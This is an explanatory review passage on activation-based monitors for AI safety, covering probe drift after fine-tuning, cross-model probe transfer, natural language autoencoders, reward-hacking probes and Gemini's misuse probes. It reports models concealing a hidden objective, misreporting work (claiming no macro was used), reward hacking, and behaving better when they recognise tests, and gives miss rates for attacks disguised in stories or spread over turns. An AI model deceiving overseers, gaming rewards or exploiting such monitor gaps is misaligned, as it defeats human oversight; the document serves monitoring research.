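Even brief fine-tuning can change the threshold's false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim trained LoRA modules for Mistral 7B on a safety dataset and on general instructions. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target with safety training and 1.6 times the target with general instructions. The rate did not rise steadily with more training. Each dataset had only one training run, but the result suggests that developers should run the check even when an update is small or meant to improve safety.

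### Checking and resetting the threshold

The false-alarm rate depends on the average score of harmless prompts and on how widely the scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share above a threshold $T$ is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 2.33, the false-alarm rate is 1%. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the rate rises to 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the rate rises to about 6%.

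Shire and Kim tested whether these two changes were enough to explain the failures. They rescaled the old scores to have the new mean and spread, then counted how many exceeded the threshold. The estimated change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual one in 57 of 63 comparisons, compared with 46 when they adjusted only the mean. Among the 22 comparisons in which the rate had clearly changed, the counts were 17 and 9. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a failure only after the fact.

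The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. Developers can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimate the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of the prompts' scores. This check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of those changes. The estimate also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Counting how many stored prompts set off the alarm is easier and worked about as well, flagging 94% of the changes and correctly clearing 89% of the other cases.

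If the false-alarm rate has changed, developers can use the same harmless prompts to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 of them, Shire and Kim brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons. But a new threshold can't make up for a probe that has become worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the first Mistral update in the table, the monitor with its new threshold detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

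Realignment doesn't reliably restore the false-alarm rate either. Shire and Kim tested it on 27 updates and datasets, including their own fine-tunes, and the AUC stayed acceptable throughout. But with ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, the false-alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a Procrustes rotation, the fit used in one of the older similarity measures, it was off by that much in 13.

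One possible reason is that a least-squares map can compress the scores. If it reduces the standard deviation of harmless scores from 1 to 0.8, a threshold of 2.33 is now 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The order of the scores hasn't changed, so the AUC stays the same. Developers should therefore check the threshold after realigning a probe.

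### Probes built to move between models

Realignment corrects a probe after the model has changed. Another approach is to train the probe on measurements that should change less between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called *anchors*. For anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$, the new representation of an input $x$ is

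$$r(x)=\big[\theta(h(x),h(a_1)),\dots,\theta(h(x),h(a_k))\big],\qquad \theta(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

If an update rotates the whole space, the input and the anchors rotate together, so every angle between them stays the same. A frozen probe that uses these angles would still work after the 90-degree rotation described earlier. However, adding the same vector to every activation does change the angles, so the method doesn't protect against every kind of drift.

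The list has one entry per anchor, whatever the size of the model, so a probe trained on one model can work on another of a different width. The researchers also joined the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't need to match layers between models.

They trained probes on one model and applied them to others without any labels from the new model. When they had several source models, they picked the one whose probe worked best on the rest. The tasks included predicting the right answer to multiple-choice questions, detecting unsafe replies, and predicting partway through a solution whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. Depending on the task, the transferred probes kept an average of 85 to 99% of the above-chance AUC. In mathematics, for instance, a probe trained on the same model had an AUC of 0.818 and a transferred one had 0.780.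 Since chance is 0.5, the share kept was

$$\frac{0.780-0.5}{0.818-0.5}\approx0.88$$

For comparison, ordinary probes performed at chance when transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and number of layers. Relative representations were also more robust than ordinary probes after LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning of two Qwen 2.5 models.

The method sometimes failed even though the new model represented the property clearly. On mathematics, probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B had an AUC of about 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. Transfer to Llama 3.2 3B on one set of factual questions was also close to chance, although a probe trained on that model did well. Detection losses were larger at a fixed 10% false-alarm rate, so the AUC figures overstate how reliable the transferred monitors would be in use. A developer needs some labelled examples from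 the new model to find such failures.

### Transfer despite rotation

Sometimes a probe needs no adjustment. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (fine-tuned on reasoning written by that stronger model).

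The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the changes in the probes' AUC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. The test used XSTest, which contrasts dangerous requests with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process.

A simple calculation shows why such a rotation can do little damage. Suppose that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves with the same spread, and that their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

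$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

If the activations form two round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09 standard deviations. A 30-degree rotation reduces this to 1.81, which gives an AUC of 0.90.

In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% that this calculation predicts from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output. Tsatsos also found that directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation does not suggest that distillation specifically damaged the models' representation of harm.

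The thresholds held up less well. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29 to 42% in the base models and 38 to 68% in the distilled ones. The high rates in the base models show that the probes partly respond to alarming language. Their advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank on this second dataset, from 0.15–0.20 AUC to 0.03–0.20. A probe can therefore stay accurate after an update and still be a poor monitor, because it may never have measured harm very well.

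### Why a better fit can transfer worse

Developers who do need a map between models have to choose one, and Alpman and Altun (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* that how well a map predicts the old activations is a poor basis for that choice. They transferred probes between six models from four families, fitting each map on the models' activations for 600 unlabelled sentences. They compared a Procrustes rotation with five more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks.

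All the flexible maps fitted the sentences better than the rotation did, with an average cosine similarity to the correct activations of 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.60. But the rotation gave the best probes, with a median AUC of 0.88 across four tasks, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 for the others. It still did best when Alpman and Altun increased the number of sentences to 20,000, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

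The flexible maps minimise the average error on ordinary text, which depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most. The top quarter of directions held about 97% of the variation. But a probe may depend on the other three quarters, which held about 20% of the squared weights in the truthfulness probe and 40% in the probe for the difficulty of mathematics problems.

Ridge regression shows how a map can suppress these directions. If two models use the same coordinates and a coordinate has variance $v$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ multiplies it by

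$$\frac{v}{v+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a coordinate with variance 100 keeps 99% of its size, while one with variance 0.1 keeps only 9%. A probe that adds the two coordinates would depend almost entirely on the first, even if the second contained the information about harm. A rotation doesn't shrink any direction, so it avoids this problem, but its overall fit is worse.

Alpman and Altun also found that simple difference-of-means probes generally transferred best. On XSTest, these probes had an AUC of 0.97 after transfer, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression. A logistic probe can gain accuracy on its original model by using directions with little variation, but these directions matched less well between models.

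In Alpman and Altun's tests, the rotation also beat relative representations. With a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on XSTest, difference-of-means probes transferred by rotation detected 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 41% for the same kind of probe on relative representations. Probes trained on the new model detected 86%. The tasks and models differed from those in the original work on relative representations, and Alpman and Altun did not select the best source model, so the gap might be smaller in other settings.

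Transfer worked less well for predicting a model's own behaviour. In predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user, the AUC was 0.78 with the model's own probe and 0.71 with a transferred one. The prompts that caused this change often differed between models, so even a perfectly transferred probe could have given the wrong prediction. An update may change which prompts make a model sycophantic, whereas a harmful prompt usually stays harmful.

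### Information that a model represents but uses differently

A probe can keep working after an update even though the model now uses the information differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In one test, the models judged whether negated statements about geography were true, such as that an Indian city is not in China.

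Probes distinguished the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six base models, but some models' answers did not. The answers of the base model Apertus 1.5 8B, converted to AUC, scored about 0.27, so it tended to prefer the wrong answer. The OLMo 2 7B base model scored about 0.71. After supervised fine-tuning, both scored at least 0.99. The probes' scores did not reflect this large improvement because they were perfect for both models before and after post-training.

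Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models to find out what had changed. In Apertus, copying activations halfway through the network fully repaired the answers when they came from the tokens after the statement, but had no effect when they came from the statement itself. Fine-tuning had apparently changed how the model used the information to produce an answer.

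In OLMo 2, by contrast, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented the statement. Perfect probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a representation has stayed the same, because a probe can easily read a property both before and after a change that affects the model's performance.

Post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the post-trained versions did worse than their base models in 14 of 18 comparisons, although probes could still tell the texts apart. Accuracy also depended on the question's wording, so the decline is clearer on average than for any one model.

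On these German texts, probes transferred between the base and post-trained models with little loss at the tokens of the text, but with much more at the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. This could help explain why Duan found larger drops in AUC than Shire and Kim or Tsatsos. Duan's probes used the last token, whereas the others averaged activations over many prompt tokens. When Shire and Kim used the last token instead, the change in AUC after one update went from +0.003 to −0.048, though they also chose a new layer. The studies also used different models and monitors, so a proper test would train probes at both positions and apply the same updates.

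A monitor that reads the request's own tokens may therefore be more stable but worse at predicting what the model will do, since a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

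## 2026: activation monitors in use and tools that describe unexpected changes

A probe detects only the property that its training labels describe. If fine-tuning makes a model answer English questions in Russian, a probe for harmful requests won't flag the change, even if the probe still works well after the update. Shone and Dunlap avoid labels by using single neurons as detectors, which find harmful text better than a keyword search. But someone still has to decide what to look for.

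In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in plain English. It has helped explain faults that no existing probe covered, but it takes too much compute to run on every token, so developers still need lightweight probes for continuous monitoring.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into text and then tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the *verbaliser*, receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the *reconstructor*, reads the description and outputs an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation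 $h$. Training has two stages:

1. Have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. Train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. Have the verbaliser describe new activations. Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

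The second stage needs no labels, so nobody has to choose in advance what the descriptions will mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing $\bar h$ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

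### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The two models could score well by developing a private code. In early experiments that skipped the first stage, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. To check for such a code in the final versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

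A readable description can still be false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description named a particular chronicle that the text did not refer to. Such a false claim can still help the reconstructor, because the name of a Korean chronicle indicates that the subject is Korean history. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but deleting false claims related to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

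The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

A claim about what the model was "thinking" is harder to check than a claim about the text, which anyone can read. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain. Its description may also omit something important. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a signal that matters for safety may account for very little variance, as Alpman and Altun found when they transferred probes between models.

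### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. In all three models tested (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), the autoencoder's descriptions became more informative with training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus autoencoder's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably also do well, so the tests are more useful for comparing autoencoders than for showing that developers need one.

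A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One such bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly.

With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could identify the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text did not reliably help. However, the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the hidden objective. It also had to read the right layer, as versions trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included documents about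 the biases, a simple search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the tool while testing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

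The same pattern appeared in four other conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

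They also checked whether the descriptions captured something that affects behaviour. When a system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, Opus usually gave an even number to a user who asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference as a steering vector. Steering with this vector produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random one. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not appear reproducible through Anthropic's public interface.

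### Unspoken awareness of tests

The audit also looked for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests could look safer than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of responses were flagged, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote anything about a test.

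No one can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested the measure by changing conditions that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure in all six sets of tests they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 sets.

These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but the percentages themselves mean little. With 50 descriptions per response, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of responses ($1-0.999^{50}$), assuming the errors were independent. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions tested positive, and both were about designing evaluations, so a positive result can reflect the subject of a conversation rather than the model's view of its own situation. The measure can also miss real cases.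 In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, it wrote about being in a test more often than the descriptions indicated, apparently because the random tokens rarely fell in the relevant passage.

Describing every token would avoid that problem but would take too much computation. At about 500 tokens per description, a 10,000-token transcript would need 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Training also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An autoencoder trained on one version of a model seems to work on its fine-tuned versions, so developers might not need to train a new one for each, but the researchers did not study this carefully. Developers who reuse an autoencoder after an update should check it for the kind of failure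 that affects frozen probes.

### Probes for reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended, for example by copying the answer key. The autoencoder revealed a case in Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model wrote nothing about doing so.

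Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a cheaper way to catch such behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. It defined reward hacking broadly, to include reproducing a solution from memory when told to solve the problem independently, so many of these cases were much less serious than breaking into a company's systems.

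To find an internal signal of reward hacking, the researchers wrote simple code examples and computed a direction from the difference between mean activations. They searched web text for the passages that projected furthest along this direction. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure in general.

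But both passages only discuss cheating. A monitor that uses this direction might also raise an alarm when an agent reads about cheating or repairs a grader that others have exploited. Examples like these, labelled as harmless, would be useful in any test of the monitor's false-alarm rate.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught hacks that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. The probes also need little enough computation to run continuously, because the model has already computed the activations they read. Having a second language model read every transcript would be slow, and prohibitively expensive at the scale of Anthropic's investigation of recent cybersecurity incidents, which covered 481 million transcripts.

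In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) tested a monitor that summarises the sequence of activations in an answer with a few variables and tracks how those variables change. Qu built it on an early version of a coding model, without any model-written examples of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning then made reward hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it and identified where it occurred. This is more encouraging than the results for frozen probes after fine-tuning, but it covers only one kind of update to one kind of model.

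### Production probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put activation probes into public versions of Gemini to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of input, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

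Long prompts caused the most dramatic failure. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all of a prompt's tokens. If each harmless token scores −1 and each harmful one scores 9, a 200-token prompt that is half harmful averages 4. With the same 100 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt, the average falls to almost exactly −1.

Taking the highest score instead of the average would find the harmful passage at any length, but a long prompt also offers more chances for one harmless token to score highly by accident. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe compromises by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. In the example, one stray token with a score of 9 among nine ordinary ones gives an average of 0, while ten harmful tokens in a row give 9. The actual probe also learns how much weight to give each token. The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5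 Flash, which simply read the prompt and judged it:

| Monitor | False alarms: short prompts | False alarms: long prompts | Missed attacks: short prompts | Missed attacks: long prompts | Missed attacks: several turns | Missed attacks: disguised in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Highest-score probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
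| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The windows largely solved the problem of long prompts. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. Changes in the type of input were harder to handle. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, and over 40% of those that another model had disguised in a story. It also flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate questions about cybersecurity, almost ten times its false-alarm rate on ordinary short prompts.

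Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a *cascade*, in which the probe handles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide.

### Why most alarms can be false

Real attacks are rare, which makes even a low false-alarm rate a problem. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks that a monitor detects, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

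$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

The chosen Gemini probe detected 91.4% of short attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks, and the probe catches about 91 of them. It also flags about 7,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so only 1.3% of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless prompt in 11,000.

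A second monitor can help if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first too often. Suppose Flash checks every alarm and confirms 91.4% of the real attacks, leaving about 84. If its false-alarm rate on the flagged prompts is still 0.3%, it confirms only 21 false alarms, and 80% of the remaining alarms are real. But the flagged prompts are likely to be unusually confusing. If Flash clears only 90% of the false alarms, 700 remain, and 11% of the remaining alarms are real.

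A monitor with the same two rates would be right in 99% of its alarms if the behaviour were common, for example if half of an agent's training runs involved reward hacking. Developers can reasonably act on a single alarm in that setting, but the same score from a public chatbot would justify only a closer look.

Monitors that read text also raise false alarms. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on a study of agents' logs, AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

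### What to do after an alarm

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends that monitors trigger automatic safeguards or human review. Pausing an agent, for example, is easy to reverse if the alarm proves false. Editing the model is riskier because it also affects conversations that had no problem.

After an alarm, developers should first save the transcript and activations, then check the alarm with a method that doesn't use the same probe, such as reading the agent's actions. If the behaviour looks normal, they can rerun stored harmless prompts to see whether the monitor's false-alarm rate has risen since the last update. If it has, they should repair the monitor rather than the model.

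If the behaviour is real, the next step is to look for its cause. A steering vector might have stopped Opus from answering in Russian, but it would have left in place the faulty training examples, which also affected other languages. An alarm for reward hacking may reveal a task that the agent can't complete honestly. Goodfire recommends finding and fixing such tasks before training continues.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising runs that a monitor flags can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead confine what the model learns from flagged runs to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. This prevented reward hacking, including some that the monitor had missed, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

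If an edit still seems necessary after these checks, developers need to test it for side effects like any other correction.

### What the laboratories say

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

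Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they help with a concrete task, and should try simple methods first. They regret spending much of 2024 reducing the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations, because it was unclear what a lower error would make possible.

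In their main example of the approach, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. By this standard, natural language autoencoders' success in finding a hidden objective matters more than their reconstruction scores.

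Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that practical tests can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss subtler deception.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that practical benchmarks displace work aimed at understanding. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example of a tool that fails at both understanding and practical use, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that developers want to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The criticism is weaker for cases such as the Russian replies, where the descriptions led to a fault that researchers could confirm in the training data, than for evaluation awareness, where the only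 available checks are indirect.
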